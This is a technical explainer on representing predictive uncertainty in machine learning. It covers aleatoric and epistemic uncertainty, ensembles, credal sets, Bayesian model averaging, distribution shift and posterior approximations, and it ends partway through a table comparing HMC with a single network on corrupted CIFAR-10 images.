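# Representing uncertainty with many models: ensembles, Bayesian averaging and sets of distributions under distribution shift

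## What a single fitted distribution leaves out

Most predictive models output probabilities. For example, an image classifier may assign 0.8 to "cat" and 0.2 to "dog", and a weather model may give a 30% chance of rain. These probabilities describe how outcomes vary, but not how much evidence supports them. This omission does the most harm when inputs or outcomes differ from those in the training data, which is known as distribution shift. Bayesian averaging, ensembles of networks and sets of distributions are all meant to address this by keeping several plausible distributions instead of one.

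### Fitting one distribution

A supervised model learns from pairs of an input x and an outcome y. For each input, it outputs p(y|x), a probability for every possible outcome, called a first-order distribution. Training usually scores these probabilities with log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Log loss is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. The loss is 1 bit if the model gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.5, about 0.15 bits if it gave 0.9, and about 3.3 bits if it gave 0.1. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the average loss over the training data as low as the procedure can get it.

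Log loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. Suppose it rains on 70% of days of a certain kind. A forecast of 0.7 then costs 0.88 bits on average, a forecast of 0.5 costs 1 bit, and a forecast of 0.9 costs 1.10. Plenty of natural-looking losses fail this test. Under absolute error, a forecast q for those same days costs 0.7 − 0.4q on average, which is smallest at q = 1, so the rule rewards a forecaster for claiming certainty. Squared error passes. If the true chance is p and the forecast is q, then

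expected squared error = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

and the second term vanishes exactly when q equals p. The first term stays whatever the forecaster does, because it comes from chance. The average of this squared error over many forecasts is the Brier score, and lower is better.

With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising a proper scoring rule pushes the output towards the real frequencies, at least for inputs like those in the training set. But the loss has no term for how much evidence supports a forecast, and the output cannot represent it.

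### Two coins

Suppose one coin has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses and another has never been tossed. The sensible probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5 for both, for the first coin because of its record and for the second because nothing favours either side. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a survey that much later work takes as its starting point, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) show formally that averaging over all possible biases with equal weight gives the same probability, 1/2, as complete certainty that the coin is fair. They cite the statistician Ronald Fisher, who called these "two quite different states of knowledge".

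Both coins have a single-toss probability of 0.5, but that number does not capture how they differ over more than one toss. If every bias is treated as equally plausible before any tossing, ten heads in a row raise the probability of heads to 0.505 for the much-tossed coin and to 0.917 for the untouched one. Before any new tosses, the chance of two heads in succession is about 0.25 for the much-tossed coin and 1/3 for the untouched one, since a head on the first toss would be evidence of a bias towards heads.

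Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about an outcome that would remain even for someone who knew the true outcome probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about what those probabilities are, and more knowledge could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A reader who knows no Swahili may be as unsure of the answer as of a fair coin toss, but a dictionary can resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

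Someone who must bet immediately on a single toss can ignore the distinction, and Bayesians often use this point to defend a single averaged probability. The distinction matters when the person can also decline to answer, wait, or collect more data where that would help.

Neural networks are often in the position of the untouched coin, but their outputs don't show it. In the 2019 survey, EfficientNet, then a recent image classifier, gave 83% to "typewriter keyboard" for one test picture and 88% to "stone wall" for another, and was wrong both times. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the limitation to the form of the output. A softmax layer, the last step that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities summing to one, treats the fitted link between input and outcome as exactly right, so those probabilities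 can express only aleatoric uncertainty.

The fitted link may be wrong for two reasons. First, there may have been too little training data to find the best model in the class. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call this gap approximation uncertainty, and it shrinks as data accumulate. Second, the class may contain no model that matches the process. This is misspecification, and no amount of data corrects it. They noted that most methods handle only the first problem and assume the model class is correct. They thought this assumption fairly safe for deep networks, which can approximate almost any function. Under shift, that flexibility is less reassuring, because it leaves the network's predictions almost unconstrained in regions where it has no data.

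### Weights or sets

An alternative to using a single distribution is to weight many of them with a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over first-order distributions. With the same flat prior as before, the second-order distribution for the much-tossed coin puts about 95% of its weight on biases between 0.47 and 0.53. For the untossed coin, it is flat from 0 to 1. Both have the same mean, but their spreads show how precisely each coin's bias is known, which a single first-order distribution leaves out.

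The other way is to list the plausible distributions without weighting them, as a credal set does. The coin tossed many times gets a short interval of biases, while the coin never tossed gets the whole interval from 0 to 1.

Wang and colleagues built both a second-order distribution and a probability interval from the outputs of the same group of networks, so any difference in performance had to come from the representation. If three networks give rain a probability of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, weighting them equally produces a second-order distribution with an average of 0.43. Keeping only the extremes, without weights, produces the interval from 0.2 to 0.6.

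The argument for sets is that weights represent ignorance poorly. Weights must add up to one, so a new candidate takes weight from the others, whereas a set can grow without this trade-off. A flat weighting is also less neutral than it seems, because it depends on which quantity is weighted evenly. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use the example of a cube of unknown size. If its edge is between 1 and 2 metres and all lengths are equally likely, the chance that the edge is under 1.5 metres is one half. If all volumes from 1 to 8 cubic metres are equally likely instead, that chance falls to 34%, although both weightings are meant to express the same ignorance about the cube's size. The drawback of sets is that a far-fetched candidate stretches an interval just as much as a credible one, and the set gives users no basis for discounting it.

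### Splitting the entropy

A second-order distribution is too unwieldy for most decisions, so practitioners boil it down to a few numbers. The commonest recipe uses Shannon entropy, which for a distribution p is the sum of −p(y) log₂ p(y) over the outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. For a collection of models that each give a distribution for the same input,

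entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the individual predictions + mutual information

The left-hand side represents total uncertainty, the average entropy represents the aleatoric part, and the mutual information represents the epistemic part. Mutual information is how much uncertainty about the outcome would drop, on average, if we learned which model was right. It is zero when all the models agree and is never negative, because the entropy of the averaged distribution is never below the average of the individual entropies. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a recent survey, credits the formal version to Depeweg and colleagues in 2018 and calls it standard for choosing which data to label next, declining to answer, and spotting inputs from a new source.

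In every row of the following table, the average probability of heads is 0.5, so the total is always 1 bit and only the split changes.

| Distributions in play | Total (bits) | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, both giving heads 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two models, one giving 0 and the other 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two models, giving 0.1 and 0.9 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Coin with 500 heads in 1,000 tosses | 1 | 0.9993 | 0.0007 |
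| Coin never tossed, all biases equally weighted | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

Entropy is only one possible measure of uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) defines uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action in the decision that a prediction is meant to inform. Under this definition, log loss gives entropy and squared error gives variance. Variance splits in the same way as entropy, into the average of p(1 − p) across the models plus the variance of p between them. The total is 0.25 both for the two models that give 0 and 1 and for the two that both give 0.5, but it is all between-model variance in the first case and none of it is in the second.

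### A disputed division

The two-way split has been heavily criticised since late 2024, and critics often target the second row of the table. In *Position*, a paper that calls for a rethink of uncertainty in language-model agents, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) asked how much epistemic uncertainty remains when a learner has narrowed the candidate models to two, one giving an outcome probability 0 and the other probability 1. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if measured by how much the models disagree, but close to zero if measured by how many remain, as in axioms that Wimmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, because all but two have been ruled out. A third approach considers how much training data lies near the input, so it cannot answer the question unless the data are specified.

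Both sides are partly right. The learner with two opposite candidates cannot make a useful prediction, but a single toss would tell it which candidate is correct. Mutual information measures only the predictive side, so the untouched coin, the plainest case of ignorance in the table, scores 0.28 bits while the pair of opposed models scores 1. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists among the measure's known defects that it does not peak under complete ignorance.

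The boundary of aleatoric uncertainty is also unclear. A straight line fitted to data that follow a curve will have some error however much data is collected. Kirchhof and colleagues describe one camp that calls this error aleatoric, because even the best straight line cannot remove it, and another that calls it reducible, because a better model class can. Under the definition above it is epistemic, since someone who knew the true probabilities would not make the error. Even then, the division makes sense only once one has fixed what counts as an input, because the true probabilities depend on what the input contains. Two classes that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly when a second is added, and *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that a coin toss becomes largely predictable for anyone who knows the coin's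 full physical state.

Many papers define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove, and then measure it by mutual information. In the criticism most relevant to distribution shift, Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that this definition and this measure can contradict each other. The proof uses a world with two locations, where all training data come from location 0 and outcomes there are fair coin flips. A hidden switch determines the outcome at location 1 but has no effect at location 0. The mutual information between the switch and the outcome at location 1 is therefore 1 bit whether there are ten training points or ten million, but one observation at location 1 reduces it to zero. Young accordingly distinguishes between uncertainty that more of the same data can remove and uncertainty that only data from elsewhere can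 remove.

A similar result holds when a small share of the training points comes from location 1. Uncertainty falls eventually, but Young shows that the number of points needed grows in inverse proportion to that share. If one point in 10,000 comes from location 1, a data set of 1,000 points is nearly as uninformative as an empty one.

The aleatoric and epistemic parts are also hard to separate in practice. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* reports that when Mucsányi and colleagues computed both for twelve methods, the two rankings of inputs had correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Measures that correlate this closely cannot be isolating two separate causes. Some of the entanglement is arithmetic, because the number of outcomes caps total entropy, so a high aleatoric term leaves little room for an epistemic one. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic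 Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) argues that the formula itself confines the pairs of values to a particular shape. It also cites findings that the epistemic term can shrink as models grow larger, even when the training data remain just as limited. The ICLR post recommends keeping the two words and stating each time which quantity they refer to, which seems right.

### How deployment data can differ

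Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution that produced the training data and the one the model is used on. The joint probability of an input x and an outcome y can be written as p(x) p(y|x) or p(y) p(x|y), and the main kinds of shift correspond to changes in different factors.

**Covariate shift** is a change in the frequency or kind of inputs while p(y|x) stays the same. For example, a pedestrian detector trained on summer footage is used in a snowy winter. People in thick coats should still be labeled as pedestrians, but the training data included few of them.

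**Label shift** is a change in how frequent the outcomes are while the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same. Suppose a clinic's model is fitted in a quiet season, when 5% of patients have flu. If 80% of patients with flu have a fever and 10% of the others do, a patient with a fever has a 30% chance of having flu. In an epidemic where 30% of patients have flu and its symptoms are unchanged, that chance rises to 77%, so the model's old estimate is far too low.

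**Concept shift** is a change in the relation between input and outcome. For example, a bank's model has learned the loan default rate for applicants with a given income and debt. Interest rates then rise, and applicants with the same income and debt now default more often.

Unseen classes are a more serious problem. If a machine trained to sort paper, glass and metal is given a battery, its probabilities must still add up to one over those three materials, so any label it assigns is wrong, however confident. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls this ontological uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether the analyst's categories and model class are adequate, and treats it as separate from both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

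Keeping several models helps more under covariate shift than under concept shift. Under covariate shift, models that agree on the training inputs may make different predictions on the new ones, and this disagreement is a usable warning. Under concept shift, the loan applications look exactly as they did before, so every model fitted to the old records can agree on the same wrong answer. One can estimate a coin's bias from a run of tosses, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that if somebody may swap the coin between tosses, assessing the uncertainty becomes difficult "if not impossible".

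### Three jobs for an uncertainty estimate

Researchers have no correct value of an input's epistemic uncertainty to compare an estimate against, so they judge the estimate by how useful it is. They use such estimates for at least three purposes.

The most familiar goal is to state correct probabilities. A model is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts, so that those it gives a probability of 0.7 happen 70% of the time. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) describes how to calculate expected calibration error. Predictions are grouped into bins by stated probability, and the error is the average gap between the mean stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the predictions. If 600 forecasts of 0.9 come true 80% of the time and 400 forecasts of 0.6 come true 60% of the time, the error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

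Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day has a calibration error of zero but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score is more demanding because it also rewards forecasts that separate wet days from dry ones. The constant forecast scores 0.21, and a perfect one scores 0.

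Neither score distinguishes ignorance from chance. If half the coins in a box are two-headed and half are two-tailed, forecasting a 0.5 probability of heads for a single toss of each is calibrated and gives a Brier score of 0.25, exactly as it would for a box of fair coins. One trial toss per coin would allow forecasts that bring the score for the trick coins to zero, while the score for the fair coins would stay at 0.25. But the original forecasts don't show which kind of coin the box holds. Hoarau adds that a model can pass the ordinary calibration test even if it errs in opposite directions on two groups of inputs with the same average prediction but different spreads, because the errors cancel out.

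A second use of uncertainty scores is to rank predictions by how likely they are to be wrong. The usual measure of this ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving them all doesn't change it, and a badly calibrated model can still have a high AUROC. In selective prediction, the model uses this ranking to decline the most uncertain cases. The test is whether accuracy on the remaining cases rises as the model declines more.

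The third job is to flag unfamiliar inputs, which is called out-of-distribution detection. AUROC is used here too, this time to measure how well the model tells inputs from a new source apart from inputs like the training data. Good error ranking does not guarantee good detection. A model is likely to mislabel a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, even though such digits are familiar. It may also give the right label to a child's crayon drawing of a cat that is unlike anything in the training set.

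Methods that do well at one task can be ordinary at another. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared methods on the ImageNet picture collection. A single network was highly competitive at selective prediction, but a deep ensemble (several networks trained separately from different random starts) clearly beat it at detecting pictures from very different sources. According to ICLR Blogposts, even ranking errors by AUROC and declining to answer had different winners in Mucsányi and colleagues' results. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not help the bank whose applicants have begun to default more often, because its inputs are still familiar.

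## Bayesian model averaging: how a prior becomes uncertainty about new inputs

Bayesian model averaging is the standard way to weight many models. It gives every model in a class a starting weight, raises or lowers that weight according to how well the model predicted the data, and forecasts with the weighted average. The data largely determine the average for inputs like those in the training set, but for unlike inputs the forecast depends mostly on the analyst's starting assumptions.

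### From prior to prediction

The prior, p(w), gives a probability to each setting w of the model's parameters before any data arrive. The likelihood, p(D|w), is the probability that the model with setting w gave to the outcomes in the data set D. Multiplying the two, and dividing by p(D) so that the weights add up to one, gives the posterior:

p(w|D) = p(D|w) p(w) / p(D)

This is Bayes' rule applied to models. For a new input x\*, the posterior weights then average the predictions of all the models:

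p(y\*|x\*, D) = ∫ p(y\*|x\*, w) p(w|D) dw

Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and all three are equally likely beforehand. The probability of three heads in a row is then 0.008, 0.125 or 0.512, respectively. Dividing each of these by their sum gives posterior weights of 1.2%, 19.4% and 79.4%, and the averaged chance of heads on the next toss rises from 0.5 to 0.73.

The prior matters most when data are scarce. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) considers a family of priors for a coin, indexed by α. After s heads in N tosses, the averaged probability of heads is (s + α)/(N + 2α). If the first toss lands heads, the flat prior (α = 1) gives a probability of 2/3 for heads on the next toss. With α = 0, the formula returns the observed frequency, so a single head gives a probability of 1 and a variance of 0. That estimate is unbiased over many repetitions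 but far too confident after one toss. Any larger α biases the estimate towards 0.5. The paper concludes that this bias is negligible where data are plentiful and desirable where they are scarce, which means that calibration on familiar inputs and caution on unfamiliar ones are separate requirements.

### A line through the origin

A regression with one parameter shows where uncertainty about a new input comes from. Let the outcome be y = wx plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and let the prior for the slope w be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. In this model precisions (the reciprocals of variances) add up. The prior contributes 1 and each observation contributes the square of its input. If the squared inputs sum to 99, the posterior precision is 100 and the posterior variance of w is 0.01. The variance of a new outcome at x is then

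1 + 0.01x²

where the 1 is noise and the second term is uncertainty about the slope. The total is 1.01 at x = 1, 2 at x = 10 and 101 at x = 100.

The variance formula depends on the training inputs only through the sum of their squares, so the growth in variance does not measure how unfamiliar x = 100 is. Ninety-nine observations at x = 1 give the same sum as a single observation at x = 9.95, and therefore the same variance at every input. With the single observation, the total variance is 1.99 at x = 9.95, where there is data, and 1.01 at x = 1, where there is none.

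The variance grows because a small error in the slope, multiplied by a large x, becomes a large error in the outcome. This growth depends on the form of the model. If the model is instead y = w sin(x) plus noise, and the squared values of sin(x) in the training data again sum to 99, the uncertainty about w adds 0.01 sin²(x) to the variance. This term never exceeds 0.01, however far x is from the training data.

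### Gaussian processes and local kernels

A Gaussian process places the prior directly on functions. Under it, the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution, and a kernel k(x, x′) states the covariance between the values at two inputs. Observing the function at some inputs reduces the variance at a new input x\* to

k(x\*, x\*) − k\*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k\*

where K holds the covariances among the training inputs, k\* those between the training inputs and the new one, and σ² is the noise variance. The first term is the prior variance, and the second is what the data have taught about that location.

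The regression through the origin is a Gaussian process with the kernel xx′. Its prior variance at x is x², and the data reduce this to 0.01x², a factor of 100 at every input. With a local kernel, the reduction fades with distance from the data. The most common local kernel, the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, is exp(−d²/2l²), where d is the distance between two inputs and l is a length scale. With l = 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and one observation, the variance of the function is 0.01 at the observed input, 0.64 one unit away and 0.98 two units away. Beyond that, it is practically back at its prior value of 1. In a classifier with a local kernel and a zero-mean prior, the averaged probability likewise returns to 0.5 far from the data.

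This makes uncertainty lower where training data are dense. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, show that the term subtracted from the prior variance resembles a kernel density estimate, a standard measure of how densely data lie around a point. The epistemic uncertainty is therefore roughly a constant minus the density of the training inputs. They add that such estimates deteriorate badly as the number of input dimensions grows, so this behaviour is easiest to justify on low-dimensional problems.

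### Growing confidence in ReLU networks

Most neural networks do not return to the prior in this way. Many use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, z) for an input z. A network of these units divides its input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function in each. A straight path away from the data eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the gap between the top two class scores generally grows in proportion to distance, and the softmax turns this growing gap into near-certainty.

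Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, under a mild condition on the weights, scaling up almost any input to a ReLU network drives its confidence in some class to 1. Rescaling the softmax scores by a constant doesn't prevent this. They also proved that networks of RBF units, which respond only near fixed centres, approach equal probabilities for all classes far from those centres. The ReLU theorem needs an unbounded input space, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Hein and colleagues still constructed noise images that received high confidence.

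Averaging over weights mitigates the problem. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, studied two-class networks with a Gaussian distribution over the weights. If a score has mean m and variance v, the averaged probability is approximately the logistic function of

m / √(1 + πv/8)

Far from the data, m grows in proportion to distance and v in proportion to distance squared, so the numerator and denominator grow at the same rate and their ratio approaches a constant. Confidence therefore levels off below 1. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that a Gaussian over the last layer's weights alone is enough to produce this limit.

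Even when confidence far from the training data stays below 1, its limit can be as high as 0.9997. The limit depends on how uncertain the weights are. A wider prior lowers it but also lowers confidence on familiar inputs, so the analyst cannot widen the prior freely. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), by the same three researchers, addresses this weakness by adding a Gaussian process equivalent to infinitely many ReLU units spread over the input space. The variance of this process grows with the cube of distance, which outpaces the mean and brings the class probabilities back to equality.

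The table applies the approximation to a score whose mean is half the distance from the origin. The last row adds a variance equal to 0.01 times the cube of the distance.

| Confidence at distance | 1 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fitted slope | 0.62 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian slope, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.986 | 0.9996 | 0.9997 |
| Gaussian slope, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
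| Standard deviation 0.5, plus cubic variance | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

The extension can be attached to a network after training, and it leaves the mean of the scores unchanged. The added variance is designed to be negligible around the origin, where the data are centred, and large elsewhere. In its basic form, the extension therefore adds little uncertainty in a gap between two groups of training inputs.

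### A test with known probabilities

Grefsrud and colleagues compared six methods on artificial data, for which they could calculate the true class probabilities exactly. Each input was a point in the plane from one of two overlapping classes, which differed only in how far their points tended to lie from the centre. They used two main data sets, with training samples of 250 to 10,000 points. Four of the methods used neural networks: an ensemble, an ensemble with a modified loss, a network that outputs a second-order distribution, and Monte Carlo dropout, which averages over copies of one network with randomly chosen units switched off. The other two were nonparametric Bayesian models: a Gaussian process classifier and a Dirichlet process mixture, which models the density of the inputs as well as their classes. The training data became sparse beyond a radius of 20 or 30, depending on the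 data set, and they tested the methods at radii of 80 to 120 and of 700 to 1,000.

All six were reasonably well calibrated where training data were dense. Outside that region, the ReLU networks mostly gave probabilities close to 1 with an estimated uncertainty close to 0. The exceptions were noisy and not a dependable warning. The Gaussian process gave probabilities near 0.5 with high uncertainty at every sample size. The Dirichlet process mixture's probabilities started near 0.5 but drifted towards 1 as the training sample grew, which Grefsrud and colleagues suspect is a numerical fault. Replacing ReLU with the bounded tanh function sometimes made the networks' uncertainty rise away from the data.

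Two further results qualify the Gaussian process's success. In the sparse outer part of one data set, the true probabilities were extreme, and the networks' extrapolations matched them almost perfectly, while the cautious Bayesian estimates were too close to 0.5. In an extra experiment, the two classes had identical distributions, and fitting the kernel to the data shrank its overall variance towards zero. The Gaussian process still gave 0.5 everywhere, but with almost no uncertainty, even far from the data. Far from the data the model falls back on its prior, so if fitting has made that prior confident, the model's uncertainty no longer indicates that an input is unfamiliar.

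Grefsrud and colleagues caution against generalising beyond their data sets. They tested popular substitutes for Bayesian averaging, but not Laplace approximations or networks with sampled posteriors, so their experiment does not show what exact averaging over the same networks would give.

### The prior over functions

D'Angelo and Henning asked whether exact averaging would do better. A prior over a network's weights implies a prior over the functions that the network can compute. Analysts usually don't see this second prior, which depends heavily on the architecture. A standard Gaussian prior on every weight looks modest, but Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) report in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that in a network with four hidden layers of 50 units, it gives the output a standard deviation of about 1,000 at the origin.

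With suitably scaled weight priors, a network's prior over functions approaches a Gaussian process as its layers become infinitely wide, with a kernel that depends on the type of unit. This limit allows exact averaging, which D'Angelo and Henning applied to two clusters of points in the plane. The kernel of a ReLU network gave uncertainty that did not follow the data. Its prior variance changes across the input space, and its covariances don't behave like a measure of distance, so the link to density estimation fails. Networks with cosine units, by contrast, behaved much like the RBF kernel. Sampling the posteriors of ordinary-sized networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method, gave similar results. Poor approximation therefore cannot fully explain why the uncertainty is a weak signal of new inputs.

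The same pattern appeared with images. An infinitely wide ReLU network trained on handwritten digits was much more uncertain about one test digit than about one picture of clothing. These were the most uncertain digit and the least uncertain item of clothing, so the comparison shows that the ranking can fail but not how often.

Their thought experiment shows why Bayes' rule does not guarantee uncertainty at inputs far from the training data. Suppose the class contains only two functions, which differ at every input. Data from a small region soon show which is correct, and uncertainty then vanishes everywhere, including far outside that region. In Young's two-location world, by contrast, the candidates agreed on the training inputs and differed only elsewhere. Disagreement at a new input remains only if the prior gives weight to functions that fit the training data equally well but differ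 at that input.

A prior that makes a model uncertain far from its data can conflict with good prediction. D'Angelo and Henning fitted periodic data with an RBF kernel and with a periodic kernel. The model with the periodic kernel had about half the squared error on held-out data (0.014 against 0.029), but it remained confident far outside the observed range. If the pattern does continue, that confidence is justified, so a model that predicts well under covariate shift may be poor at detecting new inputs because it is confident about them.

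Analysts can try to choose a weight prior that produces the functions they want, but existing methods require them to specify the region of inputs where the desired behaviour should hold, which is difficult for inputs they haven't anticipated. D'Angelo and Henning also suggest generating inputs for which the model's uncertainty is low and checking whether they resemble the training data, which doesn't require a collection of strange test inputs.

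Bayesian networks can still be useful as detectors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) compares Bayesian networks with ordinary ones trained on 500 to 5,000 images. With 500 handwritten digits for training, the entropy of the Bayesian network's averaged prediction separated digits from clothing with an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.52 for an ordinary network. With 5,000, the AUROCs were 0.94 and 0.79. The Bayesian network trained on 500 digits also classified digits more accurately, 93% against 84%, so part of its advantage may come from being a better classifier.

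On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, both kinds of network started from weights trained on a much larger collection, and the gap between them almost closed. The AUROC for detecting pictures of textures was 0.97 for the Bayesian network and 0.96 for the ordinary one. Mutual information, the epistemic part of the total entropy, scored only 0.56 on the same test. It is calculated by subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions from the total, and this subtraction removed most of the useful signal.

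### Approximating the posterior

The integral over weights cannot be computed exactly for a network of realistic size, so practitioners approximate the posterior. Each approximation can change the uncertainty at new inputs, even if the prior was well chosen.

The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network. It treats the fitted weights as the peak of the posterior, measures how sharply the log posterior curves there, and substitutes a Gaussian with the same peak and curvature. Weights that the data determine closely get a small variance. The method needs no retraining, but the full covariance matrix for a million weights has a trillion entries, so large networks need a cruder version, such as one that covers only the last layer. The method ignores any solution far from the one that training found, and the Gaussian can be a poor approximation even near that solution. Foong,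 Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that networks fitted the data very badly when their weights were drawn from the Gaussian. Replacing the network with its linear approximation around the fitted weights greatly improved predictions. The variance then has the same form as in the regression through the origin, with the output's sensitivity to each weight taking the place of x.

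Mean-field variational inference gives each weight an independent Gaussian and adjusts all the means and variances during training. The objective rewards fit to the data and penalises distance from the prior, which is equivalent to bringing the approximation as close as possible to the posterior by one measure of divergence. This only doubles the number of parameters, but it discards every correlation between weights. Consider the function a + b|x|, which two ReLU units can produce, with standard Gaussian priors on a and b, noise of variance 1, and 50 observations at each of x = −1 and x = 1. The data constrain a + b tightly but a alone only weakly. In the exact posterior, a can vary widely as long as b compensates, and the function's variance is 0.01 at the observed inputs and 0.50 at x = 0. Independent Gaussians cannot represent this compensation, so the best mean-field fit has a variance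 of 0.02 at the observed inputs and only 0.01 at x = 0, where there are no data.

The same failure occurs on real data. Foong and colleagues took standard regression data sets, sorted them by one input at a time and held out the middle third for testing. On two of the sets, building energy and naval engines, mean-field inference did about as badly as a single network, whose average log score was dozens or hundreds of nats (natural-log units) worse than the linearised Laplace approximation's. Mean-field inference had been among the best methods on ordinary random splits of the data, so the problem had not shown up in the usual benchmark.

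Researchers dispute how far this extends to deep networks. In the paper on expressiveness, Foong and colleagues proved limits on the variance between clusters only for networks with one hidden layer. They also proved that with two hidden layers a mean-field approximation can represent essentially any pattern of means and variances. *Liberty or Depth* (Farquhar, Smith and Gal, 2020) argues from similar results that depth makes weight correlations unnecessary, and reports no significant difference in deep image classifiers between versions of a method with and without them. But training may not find a good approximation even if one exists, and Foong and colleagues still saw overconfident predictions between clusters when they trained deeper networks on small problems. A comparison on ordinary test images could miss such a failure, as the random splits did.

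Monte Carlo dropout is easier to add to an existing design. Dropout switches off a random subset of units at each training step to prevent overfitting. The Monte Carlo version keeps doing so at prediction time, runs the same input through the network many times, and treats the spread of the outputs as uncertainty. For a network with one hidden layer and no dropout on the inputs, Foong and colleagues proved that the variance at any point between two others cannot exceed the larger of the variances at those two points. Such a network therefore cannot give more uncertainty in a gap than at the better-known inputs on both sides. If inputs are dropped as well, then even in a deep network the variance cannot be small at both of two inputs whose average predictions differ substantially.

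Stochastic-gradient sampling does not assume a fixed shape for the posterior. In its basic form, stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, each training step uses a small batch of data and adds random noise of a prescribed size. The weights then keep moving among plausible settings instead of settling on one, and the analyst saves copies along the way and averages their predictions. In theory, the copies come to represent the true posterior if the run is long enough and the steps shrink. A run of practical length may visit only some of the plausible solutions, and both the finite steps and the small batches introduce error. Each saved copy also adds another full network to run at prediction time. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) describes such sampling as requiring a prohibitive amount of computation for large models.

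Toure and Stephens propose a way to restore some correlations between weights within variational inference, using fewer parameters. Their method writes each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices and gives each entry of the thin matrices an independent Gaussian. If the thin matrices have 15 columns, a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights needs only 30,000 entries, and weights that share entries vary together. In tests on tabular, text, time-series and image data, they report that the method detected unfamiliar inputs substantially better than mean-field inference and used up to 33 times fewer parameters than an ensemble of five networks. The ensemble could still assign higher probability to the correct outcomes on familiar data. The factorisation also excludes every weight matrix that cannot be written as such a product, so it changes which functions the average includes as well as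 how it weights them.

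## Two ways Bayesian averaging fails under shift

Approximating the posterior can make a Bayesian network predict badly on shifted data, but exact averaging can also fail, for two nearly opposite reasons. The posterior can stay as wide as the prior in directions in weight space that the training data don't constrain, so arbitrary weights affect the predictions. It can also concentrate around a model that is wrong outside the training range.

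### A posterior sampled at great expense

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples weights from the posterior by simulating a particle sliding over the posterior's surface. Each simulated path takes many small steps, and an accept-or-reject test at the end corrects the error from their finite size. Full-batch HMC computes every step from the whole training set, so it avoids the error that small batches add to stochastic-gradient sampling. Given enough time, its samples come from the true posterior.

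Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, applied this version to ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. They wanted a reference for judging methods that need less computation, rather than a practical tool. Each sample took 70,248 steps, or about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips. They ran three chains from separate random starts, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240, for a total of 720. This took as much computation as more than 60 million epochs (passes through the data) of ordinary training, compared with 500 epochs for an ordinary network in the same study.

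On clean test images, averaging over the samples gave better accuracy and log scores than a deep ensemble of 50 networks. The researchers then used CIFAR-10-C, which contains versions of the test images corrupted at five intensities by damage such as noise, blur and pixelation. The table shows averages over three runs. Its last column gives the share of corrupted images on which a method chose the same class as HMC. For HMC itself, the column compares one chain with the other two.

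| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement with HMC, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 72.0% |
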